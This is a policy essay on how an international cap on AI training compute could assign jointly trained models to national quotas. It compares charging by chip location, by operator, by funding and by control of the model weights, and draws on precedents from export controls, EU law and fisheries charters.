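# Attributing pooled AI training compute by who controls the resulting model weights

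## Compute caps, national quotas and shared facilities

A cap on AI training compute is a limit, agreed between states, on the computation used to train AI models. States could set a yearly world total and give each state a share, called a national quota. The accounting gets difficult once states train models together. Suppose four states fund a computing centre in one of them, and a team from another of the four designs and trains a model there. The compute has to count against somebody's quota, and it isn't obvious whose. One answer is to count it against the quota of whoever controls the finished model. No published treaty proposal appears to set out that rule in full, though existing proposals, laws and treaties contain most of its parts.

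### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In training, computer chips process a large amount of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output is good enough. The resulting weights are saved as files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Running the model, which engineers call "inference", uses the weights to calculate an answer to a question without changing them.

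Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this quantity from FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip or cluster.

The rules for counting compute matter once a legal limit depends on the count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a draft treaty meant to stop states and companies from building AI far beyond human ability. They count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the number format the chips used, whichever gives the higher figure, so a developer gains nothing by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Their definition of a training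 run also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which developers adapt a working model.

Because the same chips can train models and run them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) separates training compute from possession of computing infrastructure. A quota needs a record of what a state trained, since its stock of chips shows only what it could train in a year. That record is weak at present. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules on training compute in the EU and in a 2023 US executive order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

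### What existing proposals limit

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They therefore limit compute, which can at least be defined and measured. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and chips are fairly easy to find and count because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports both arguments from the wider literature. Another reason to act at the training stage is that once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to police its use, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive.

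Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. A limit that looks strict when it is signed would be loose a few years later unless somebody lowers it, so most proposals include a procedure for revising it. Revisions could also raise the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies a treaty whose parties do this in steps as the risks come under control.

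The proposed caps on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the prohibition starts at 10^23. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with three others. Al Ramiah and colleagues put the ceiling at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) both put it at 10^27, with licensing from 10^25. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25. The strictest ceiling is deliberately set below the compute used for these existing models, to leave a margin for better methods.

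All of these limits apply to a single run or a single model. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state commits not to conduct a run above the threshold or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The article does not add runs together, so a state could, with the inspectors' approval, train fifty models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and stay within the limit, even though they would use 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

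A yearly cap limits total compute, so every run, including failed ones, leaves less for the others. Under the counting rules in *Keep the Future Human*, trial models that developers discard do not count towards the compute of the model they keep. This is sensible when the aim is to measure how much compute went into one model. A national quota could hardly exclude the discarded trials, because the chips still performed the computation and the developers learned from it.

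Several authors have come close to proposing national quotas for training compute. The closest is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In passages quoted by the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries limit growth in their production of robots and computing chips to fourfold a year, and the United States has a cap of 5 billion "H100-equivalents" in 2032 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity). According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), companies buy tradable permits to build within the cap. These national limits apply to hardware, which its owners may use for training or for anything else.

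*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit in FLOP with tradable allowances, but only for running models for consumers, out of concern that a limit on all AI computing would damage research. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "compute usage quotas" in a diagram of rules a regime might contain, but do not work out the details. Treaty proposals instead limit the compute used in each training run, so a national quota of training compute is for now a hypothetical addition.

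Adding national quotas to a per-run limit would restrict how many experiments a state with many chips could run just below that limit, but the total would be hard to divide between countries. The review of *AI 2040* finds no natural point of agreement between China and the United States on caps, at least for robots, because a per-capita limit would cut into China's lead and the United States would object to freezing current numbers. For compute, the two governments would presumably swap positions, because the United States is ahead.

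### Why states would share a facility

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Its count for October 2025, in H100-equivalents, is 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 together. This count is now more than a year old and cannot be the whole stock, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

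The blueprint is a plan for the states in the third group, which it calls "bridge powers". These are mid-sized economies that have researchers, data and some chips but can't keep up with the leaders alone. The argument for joining forces is that states can split the cost of training, which stays the same however many people later use the model. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users in each country. If training costs F and serving one user costs c, a state with u users that trains alone pays F + cu. If n states split the training cost equally, each pays F/n + cu and saves F(1 − 1/n), whatever its population.

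F is large and growing. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Over the same years, the cost of the chip cluster needed for the run rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. At the 2028 figure, four equal partners would pay $1.65 billion each for the run. The projection extends past growth rates, and Abecassis and colleagues repeat a warning that the underlying estimates are unreliable. Other forecasts they cite are mostly higher, which would strengthen the case for sharing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier runs to move out of reach of all but the richest companies and states, and argued on similar grounds for a joint project of the United States and its allies.

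Abecassis and colleagues grant that downloading a free model a few months behind the best may be enough for many of the bridge powers' commercial purposes. But they argue that it would leave these states dependent on others, since licences can exclude military use and the leading states may stop the release of models once these become dangerous enough. This argument seems right for defence and critical infrastructure but weaker for everything else, and the money a state would put into a shared facility probably depends on how much weight it gives to those two uses.

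National quotas would give states another reason to train a model jointly, which the blueprint does not discuss. Joint training would save quota as well as money. If four states each train a model of the same size, they use four times the compute of one joint model, and the smaller states may not have enough quota to train one at all.

A treaty might even require that the largest permitted training runs take place at a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such proposals. A draft by Tolga Bilge reserves runs above 10^23 FLOP for the laboratory, and one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil reserves runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under a yearly total, the equivalent would be a facility reserve, a part of the global cap that the parties set aside for the pooled facility and do not count against any single state's quota.

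Two features of the blueprint matter for the accounts. First, it foresees fewer core facilities than participating states, so most members would train on chips in another state's territory. Second, it lets the founders decide what happens to a finished model. They might license it to the members, run it centrally and give members access, or release it to everybody. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. Members who pay for a run could therefore get very different things, depending on what the founders choose.

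### Why a shared run needs an attribution rule

Shared facilities cause little trouble under a per-run limit, because the state hosting the chips and the state whose team is using them can both be held responsible for an oversized run without harm. Under a yearly total, however, each run has to reduce the remaining allowance by exactly the amount of compute it used. The following example, which is used throughout and has invented figures, shows what goes wrong otherwise.

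The global cap is 10 units a year, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP. A team from state A trains one model at a pooled facility in state H and uses 1.5 units. H, A, B and D all pay for it.

| Account | Units a year | Part in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Facility reserve | 2 | available to the pooled facility |
| Host state H | 3 | has the chips on its territory, pays |
| Member A | 2 | its team trains the model, pays |
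| Member B | 1 | pays |
| Member D | 0.5 | pays |
| All other states | 1.5 | none |
| Global cap | 10 | |

Training the model takes about seven times the compute used for GPT-4. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid it, while a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP under realistic but favourable conditions. At that rate, a centre with 100,000 H100s, the size of one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, would finish the 1.5 units in about two and a half weeks. In a full year it could perform about 31 units, three times the whole cap. In this example, permitted compute is much scarcer than hardware, so states have good reason to dispute whose quota the training counts against.

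Suppose first that nobody bears it. Each government has an excuse: H only supplied the building, A did its work abroad, and B and D only sent money. A still has its full 2 units to use at home. If all states then use their quotas in full and the facility uses up its reserve on other models, the accounts show 10 units, but the chips have done 11.5. Other states would notice and move as much of their training as they could to such facilities, until the cap constrained only states without partners.

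Charging every participant in full has the opposite problem. The accounts record 6 units for a run that used 1.5, so nobody may use the other 4.5 units of training that the cap allows. B is charged 1.5 against a quota of 1. D, with a quota of 0.5, is at three times its limit because it contributed to a shared project. Small states would avoid pooled facilities under this rule, though they have the most to gain from them.

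An attribution rule must therefore ensure that the charges for a run, summed across all national quotas and the reserve, equal the compute the run used. Many rules meet this requirement. A rule could charge all 1.5 units to the host, to the state whose team did the training, or to the reserve, or it could split them among the states that paid. The run would fit within H's quota, A's quota or the reserve, but it is too large for B's or D's quota.

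## Charging by location, by operator or by funding

A location rule charges a run to the state where the chips are located. An operator rule charges it to the state whose organisation designs and runs the training job. A funding rule divides the charge among the states that paid, in proportion to their payments. None of these rules requires knowing who ends up with the model. To illustrate the funding rule, suppose that H pays 40% of the cost of the run, A 30%, B 20% and D 10%.

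| State | Quota | Charge by location | Charge by operator | Charge by funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state H | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Member A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Member B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Member D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the same run, A is charged 1.5 units, 0.45 units or nothing, depending on the rule. With differences that large, governments would arrange their shared projects to suit whichever rule the treaty contained. Some existing laws already count chips by country, define developers by what they do, or allocate computing time by payment. Their drafters weren't trying to divide a quota, but they ran into some of the same difficulties.

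### The location rule

Under the location rule, inspectors would record the training operations that chips on a state's territory perform. The rule would charge H 1.5 of its 3 units, leaving 1.5 for its own developers. This is fairly easy to check because a large data centre stays where it is, and the number of chips and the hours they run put an upper limit on the compute. Inspectors would still have to separate training from inference, but they wouldn't need to know who wrote the code, who paid or who received the weights. The rule also works for a facility spread over several countries. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), which sets the terms for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, allows for sites in several member states that work as one technical unit. Each host state could be charged for the training done on its own territory.

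The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips went, came closest to a location rule in practice. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into groups. The United States and 18 allies could obtain chips with few restrictions, while the strict existing controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed in place. Every other country got the same allocation for 2025 to 2027: 790 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of chip speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so this was roughly 50,000 H100s. The National Law Review explained that the bureau would by default approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. A government that gave satisfactory security assurances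 could obtain up to twice as much.

This was a limit on hardware, but it used the counting method a location rule would need. Each chip counted against the country where it was located until it broke or the owner moved or resold it.

The bureau also considered where a buyer and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. A US company with the most general type of data-centre authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the allied group. Companies with a national authorisation had a separate limit, which rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s for each company in each country in 2027. Because these chips were exempt from the country's limit, a country could have several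 hundred thousand chips on its territory while only 50,000 counted towards its allocation.

The rule also contained a separate control on model weights, which matters more for pooled training. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights.) The run in the example would be large enough to fall under this requirement. The bureau's reason was that thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The rule put no new restriction on people abroad who use a model through an application or a programming interface.

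Renting chips remotely required separate provisions. Buyers who used the main exception for allied countries had to certify that they would not rent out enough computing to train such a model to companies based outside the group. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a "red flag", or warning sign, for cloud providers that help to train these models, which also depended on where the client or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Officials counted chips by country, but they evidently did not think they could tell from the count who would get the models.

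In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. So there is no record of how governments behave when chips in their territory use up an allocation, and we can only infer their behavior from their incentives.

In the example, H provides 40% of the money but 100% of the quota. Let v be the value H puts on one unit of its quota, C the compute of the run, and b everything H gains as host: its share in the model, jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some extra security. H will host without compensation only if b is at least vC. A cap is meant to make compute scarce, which raises v, so the tighter the cap, the fewer states will want to host, and those that still do will ask for payment.

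If the treaty lets states transfer quota, the members could compensate H that way. A could transfer 0.45 units to H, B 0.3 and D 0.15, which would leave every state with the same quota as under the funding rule. The only effect of the location rule would then be that the members need H's agreement, and they would be negotiating from a weak position. Once they have spent billions on a building in H and its chips, H can demand more each year, because moving out would be slow and expensive. Careful founders would fix the transfers for the life of the facility in the original agreement.

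The members could also look for a host with quota to spare. Another state may have 0.5 units, cheap electricity and no developers who want to train large models. It could host smaller runs and in effect sell its quota, much as some countries earn money by registering foreign ships. The world total would still be within the cap, but training would use allowances that would otherwise have gone unused.

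Whether this is a problem depends on what the quotas are for. If the parties care only about the world total, it does not matter much where the chips are. If they also want to stop any one state from getting too far ahead, the location rule works badly. The run in H does not count against A's quota, so A still has 2 units to use at home and can end the year with models that took 3.5 units to train. With enough willing hosts, A's quota would hardly restrict it.

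### The operator rule

Charging the operator would close that gap, at least on paper. A would be charged 1.5 of its 2 units and have 0.5 left, wherever the chips were. There is also a good economic argument for charging the people who can save compute, and the team that runs the job decides how large the model will be, how many trial runs to make and whether to restart after a failure. Hosting would not use up a host's own quota, so hosts could compete for customers on price and security.

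California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest AI models, identifies the developers it covers by their role in training. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on who owns the chips, who paid for the training or who holds the weights.

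Two parties can both fit the definition in a safety law without harm, since both can publish a safety plan or report an accident, but under a quota the overlap would matter a great deal. In the example, A's team trained the model, but the facility's board, on which all four members presumably sit, decided that the run should take place, so it could fairly be said to have initiated the training. A treaty that borrowed both halves of the Californian definition would either charge the run twice or leave the parties to argue about which half counted.

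The European Commission comes closer to naming a single party in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. If a consortium has a model built and puts it on the market, the Commission will usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, the party that carries the legal duties, although it may treat the consortium itself as the provider. Naming one coordinator would satisfy the requirement that the charges add up, but the members choose the coordinator. The EU's rules give them little reason to make an unusual choice, because the position brings mainly paperwork and liability, whereas a quota would give them a strong reason to choose a coordinator from a state with unused allowance.

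A could do this in several ways. It could set up a company in H, which has the largest quota, and second its researchers there, so that the run was charged to H. It could also have three firms run a third of the job each, which is technically possible because developers routinely stop a training run, save the weights and resume later. Suppose the 1.5 units of the "other states" belong to three countries with 0.5 each. If a firm in each country runs one stage, each country is charged its whole 0.5, and A gets the model without being charged anything. Every firm would have a genuine contract and appear in the job records under its own name.

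The obvious defence is to look at who owns the firm, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with its test of the ultimate parent company. SB 53 does something similar, but only for revenue: further duties apply when a developer and its affiliates together exceed $500 million a year. A treaty could require affiliates to add up their compute as well. This would catch A's subsidiary in H, but not the three independent firms, which have no owner in A and are merely working for a customer there. To cover them, the treaty would have to take into account whom they did the work for, and it would then no longer really be an operator rule.

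The operator's identity may also be unclear even when nobody is trying to hide it. The bureau noted that in a large data centre different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the computing power. Where different companies owned and operated the chips, it required both to hold an authorisation. That approach doesn't carry over to charging, because the same compute can't be charged in full to both companies. If the pooled facility employs its own engineers, on secondment from all four members, then no single state's organisation runs the job. The facility would be the operator, and the only suitable account would be the facility reserve.

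B and D do well from the operator rule in the short run, since they get the benefits of the model and keep their whole quotas. Every member would like somebody else to be the operator. In the example, only H and A have enough quota to do it, so they would take turns and gain most of the practical experience. A might well think the experience worth the quota. The smaller members might not think their saved quota makes up for missing that experience, if they joined partly to train their own researchers.

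### The funding rule

The funding rule treats small states better. With the payments assumed above, the run uses 20% of H's quota, 22.5% of A's and 30% each of B's and D's. Even D can take part, without hosting anything or supplying the team.

The Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation is the best existing model for charging by funding. It requires that public access time be "directly proportional" to what the EU and each participating state contribute to the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. The EU pays up to 17% of that cost, one or more states pay at least as much as the EU, and a consortium that normally includes private companies pays the rest, along with the running costs. The states' votes on a particular gigafactory are also weighted by their contributions, and decisions need 75% of all votes.

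The contributors receive machine time, which they can grant to different users for different projects. A quota system could likewise charge each run to the state whose time it used. Partners in a joint run would pool their time and split the charge accordingly. This seems fairer than dividing all runs at the facility according to who paid for the building, which would charge B for a fifth of every run, including those in which it had no part or interest.

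Either version requires assigning every euro to a country. If the EU and the states each pay 17%, the consortium pays the other 66%, and its members may come from several countries and have shareholders in many more. The regulation requires that people or companies established in the EU control the consortium's coordinator. That rule separates EU from foreign control, but it doesn't determine whether a share counts as French or Polish. Public money can also be hard to assign, because a state may fund its entire contribution with grants or loans from the EU's recovery fund. One could charge the state, because it chose to spend the money on computing, or all the EU's members, because they back the fund. These two choices could have quite different effects on a small country's quota.

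Under the same regulation, the beneficiaries are often not the states that pay. A state can give some of its access time to the joint undertaking, the EU body that manages these projects, which then offers it mainly to start-ups and small companies in any member state or in certain associated countries. Such a gift expressly does not count as a contribution under the regulation. The EU can also give free access time to projects, selected by competition, that build open frontier models. These models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe, so a country that never paid for the gigafactory could use them as freely as the countries that did.

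This is deliberate. Without quotas it is also mostly harmless, because the donor loses only money or machine time it was willing to give. Under the funding rule, a donor would also lose part of its allowance for the year. A rich state that paid for a facility to help poorer ones would have less allowance left for its own training, while the poorer states would keep theirs. Some governments would still give, but probably less.

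The opposite case is worse for the cap. Suppose that A pays no cash but supplies the research team and the data, and receives a complete copy of the weights in return. The others may only use the model through the facility. H, B and D now share the cost in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so they are charged about 0.86, 0.43 and 0.21 units. A gets the weights without using any of its quota, while D uses more than two fifths of its own on a model whose weights it doesn't get.

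States could bring about such results on purpose, since funding is much easier to disguise than a hall full of chips. H could provide land, a grid connection and cheap electricity instead of money. A could lend B the funds for a larger share and recover the loan through fees for using the facility. Auditors can put a price on land and treat a loan as a payment by the lender, but they would need access to budgets and contracts that governments dislike showing, and there are many ways to write a contract. The EU regulation, for example, already lets the EU promise to buy access time instead of paying part of the capital cost.

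Timing is a smaller problem. States pay for the building and the chips mainly at the start, and the EU keeps its share of the computing infrastructure for at least five years, but a quota covers only one year. If D leaves after two years, somebody has to decide whether its earlier payment still leads to a charge in the fourth year. An access agreement that fixes the number of hours for each year would solve most of this.

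### Fishing charters as a precedent

Governments have dealt with a related problem in fishing for about 25 years. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) and the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) limit the total catch of certain fish stocks and divide each limit into national quotas. A vessel's catch normally counts against the quota of its flag state, the state where it is registered. But a state with a quota sometimes hires a vessel and its crew from another state.

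Under the NAFO (2026) measures, all the catch from such a charter counts against the chartering state's quota, but only if certain conditions are met. The flag state must agree in writing, no flag state may have more than one vessel under charter in a year, and the fishing may last no more than six months in total. The vessel must have no record of illegal fishing, and while it fishes under the charter it may not also fish its flag state's quota or work for a second charterer. The NAFO secretariat checks the arrangement and sets the date it takes effect, so the ordinary rule presumably applies until then.

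ICCAT (2013) counts the catch in the same way. It bans a vessel outright from fishing under two charters at once, but bans it from using the flag state's quota only "to the extent possible". *Control and Inspection Measures Applicable in Zone 1* (2004), the EU's law for its own vessels, is stricter. It requires the flag state to prevent the vessel from fishing against that state's quota during the charter and to record the charter catch separately.

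The chips correspond to the vessel and the host state to the flag state. The catch counts against the charterer's quota because the vessel is fishing on its behalf, even though the charterer usually doesn't own the ship or employ the crew. Under NAFO's measures, the flag state must still make sure that the vessel obeys the rules. It also keeps a separate record of the charter catch and sends it to the charterer and the secretariat. A compute treaty could divide the work in the same way, whatever rule it adopted. H is in the best position to meter the chips and report the figures, and it can do so without having the run counted against it.

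The negotiation records contain more worries than proven abuses. In NAFO's *Report of the Working Group on Allocation of Fishing Rights* (1998), the EU's delegate said that private charters left it uncertain "who is in control of the vessels" and who made sure they obeyed the rules. The delegations agreed that a flag state could not hand over its monitoring and reporting duties, and some wanted to prohibit charters in principle, with exceptions. ICCAT's rule opens with a warning that unregulated charters might seriously undermine its measures. The clearest description of actual misconduct is in ICCAT's *Additional Measures Against Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing*, which notes that certain vessels were catching tuna although their flag states had no quota. That concerns illegal fishing in general, but a loosely written charter could give such a vessel an excuse.

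A year later the delegations were arguing about spare quota. According to NAFO's *Report of the Working Group on Allocation of Fishing Rights* (1999), France, speaking for the islands of Saint Pierre and Miquelon, wanted charters so that a party without a reliable fleet could still earn income from its quota. Japan objected to charters whose main purpose was to fill the gap between a party's quota and its capacity to fish. Canada questioned the benefit of long-term charters and wanted a two-year limit with one possible extension. It also argued that nobody should be able to charter a vessel to fish the "others" quota, a shared allowance that belongs to no single party. The facility reserve would also be a shared allowance, so the same objection would apply if one member tried to use it up through a contractor.

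France's case and Japan's objection would both come up again with compute. A state that has quota but no chips or developers can fairly say that its allowance is worthless unless it may hire others. Other states can reply that the hired party might be the real customer, which would make the contract a disguised sale of quota. NAFO eventually allowed chartering on a small scale. NAFO's *Paper on Chartering* (1999) limited it to one vessel a year for up to six months, with the consent of the flag state and a postal vote of the members, as a trial for the year 2000. The current measures no longer require a vote but keep similar limits on vessels and months. A compute treaty could likewise restrict how much of its quota a state may use through hired chips and foreign teams. This would not solve the problem of the nominal operator, but it would keep it small.

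Both organisations largely exempt bareboat charters, in which the charterer takes over the ship itself. In NAFO's discussions, this meant the vessel flew the charterer's flag for the period. The 1999 working group agreed that these charters were of no concern and asked only that parties report them, and ICCAT's rule excludes them. Because control and the flag pass to the charterer together, the ordinary way of counting already gives the right answer. The difficult cases are those where one state has authority over the vessel and another gets the fish.

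With fish, it is at least possible to see which state gets the catch. ICCAT requires a chartered vessel to unload in the charterer's ports or under its direct supervision, unless the charter provides otherwise, and a tonne of tuna that one state has landed is no longer available to the others. Model weights can be copied, so after one training run H, A, B and D could each hold a complete copy, or A could hold the only one and let the others query the model.

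## The case for charging whoever controls the weights

The location, operator and funding rules would produce the same charges in both of those cases, although A is in a far stronger position when it holds the only copy. A control rule would treat the two cases differently. It charges a run to whoever has the practical power to run, copy, change or withhold the finished model without anyone else's consent. The argument for it has four steps:

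1. States agree on national quotas to limit the AI capability that each of them can command.
2. The lasting product of a training run is the model's weights.
3. Whoever controls the weights can use that capability after the run ends, wherever it took place.
4. The charge for the run should therefore fall on whoever controls the weights.

If A keeps the only copy of the weights, the rule charges A the full 1.5 units, even if three foreign firms each ran a third of the job or B and D paid for everything. H can host the run and D can contribute money without either using any of its own quota. These results are attractive, but every step in the argument needs some qualification.

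### What the quotas are for

Governments may want to control compute to monitor or ban training above some threshold, to hold back a rival, or to keep powerful systems away from malicious groups (Barnett 2025). Step 1 fits the goal of holding back a rival. It also fits a treaty in which each rival accepts a limit because the other does. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. A government that thinks this way will care much more about which models other governments end up with than about whose data centers trained them.

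Step 1 fits badly if the parties aim to prevent dangerous training anywhere. A model trained in H's data centre could escape its developers' control, or thieves could copy it, whether the weights are meant for A, for all four members or for nobody. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. A location rule looks natural for that aim, because the government with authority over the data centre can stop the run.

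A supporter of the control rule can reply that the treaty would keep two ledgers. In the first, inspectors enter every training operation once, when the chips perform it, and subtract it from the global cap. In the second, they divide the same operations among the national quotas and the facility reserve. Control of the weights matters only in the second ledger. A run whose weights nobody keeps still uses part of the world's 10 units, and moving a charge from H to A doesn't change how much training happens.

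This is a good reply about the total, but it works only if the two ledgers agree. If the first ledger shows 1.5 units that the second charges to nobody, states can still claim their full quotas. Late in the year, the inspectors will then have to forbid training that some government thought it was entitled to.

The ledgers also wouldn't prevent a single dangerous run. H could use all 3 of its units to train one model and stay within both its quota and the cap. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training would still need a limit on each run, and H would have to enforce that limit on its own territory even when another state was charged for the compute.

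### What a run leaves behind besides weights

Barnett distinguishes two ways to make AI more capable: spending more compute and using more efficient algorithms. People who train a model usually learn something about the algorithms. If A's researchers discover during the run how to reach a given level of ability with half the compute, A's 2 units at home will achieve what 4 did before, even if another state keeps the weights. The researchers can also take home data, code and a record of what failed.

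Developing this kind of knowledge takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. According to press reports based on investor documents, the year's costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research, with research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion of research for 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development (R&D), of which only about $0.5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate), basic research and other development work.

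Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with figures from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. The last two columns below show how much a charge on the weights from final runs would miss.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Spending missed | Operations missed, if other research gets half as many per dollar |
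|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90% | 82% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77% | 63% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 88% | 78% |

The last column converts spending into operations, because a quota counts operations and the companies reported money. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since the chips sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes an error. If s is the share of spending that goes to final runs, and r is the number of operations a dollar buys in other research divided by the number it buys in a final run, then final runs account for s / (s + r(1 − s)) of all operations. Nobody has published a value for r, so the table's value of one half is an assumption. Even if r were one quarter, a charge on OpenAI's final runs would miss 70% of the operations.

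The spending figures are rough. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share for final runs falls from 9.6% to 8%. The cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, is more uncertain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per hour gives about $130 million. Its high estimates give about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's larger share drops to about 12%.

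More recent figures are less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, but this breakdown doesn't separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly seven times the 2024 total. The share used by final runs could have changed a good deal as budgets grew, but it would have to be several times larger than before for a charge on those runs to cover most of the research.

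In the example, the final run uses 1.5 units. At OpenAI's ratio, the research behind it would take another 7 to 14 units, depending on whether r is one half or one. At MiniMax's ratio, it would take 2.6 to 5.1 units. The higher figures would not fit under a cap of 10 units, so developers would have to experiment less or train smaller models. But a rule that charged only for the weights of final runs would give them no reason to do either until the whole world's allowance ran out.

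Research compute also matters in its own right. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. If a state could run four times as many experiments because the compute was not charged to it, its software would improve about 1.9 times as fast with the same labour. The exponents are a modelling choice, but it is hard to dispute that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

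Step 2 is therefore true of a final training run, where the parties are mainly paying for the weights, but mostly false of research.

### Charging research to the operator

A treaty could charge research compute to the operator's state whenever the compute does not belong to a particular set of weights. This fits the reasoning behind the control rule quite well, because the people who run an experiment learn the result and keep that knowledge when they go home. The operator therefore holds the experiment's lasting product, much as another party may hold the weights.

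If staff from all four members run the experiments and every member receives the results, the facility reserve is the better account to charge. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats agreements to pool resources separately from agreements to share knowledge. It describes pooling as quite easy to verify, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to prove that nobody is misusing the common resources. The founders could limit the reserve to research whose results go to all members, so that no member could use up the common allowance on private work.

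However, the problem of nominal operators would return. A firm in a state with spare quota could run experiments in its own name and send A a few pages of results. Inspectors would find those pages much harder to trace than a large file of weights.

Somebody would also have to decide which research belongs to which model, and this has become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, reward models (which score another model's answers during training) and later training in reasoning. Some of that work involves running existing models, so a narrow definition of training compute would exclude it, even when its only purpose is to produce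 new weights.

Recent proposals for slowing down AI companies face a similar classification problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the time and, for research, the code and data. An auditor would check how much compute went to "capabilities" work, which includes experiments, data generation and training. The paper uses an illustrative figure of 64% of all compute for this work.

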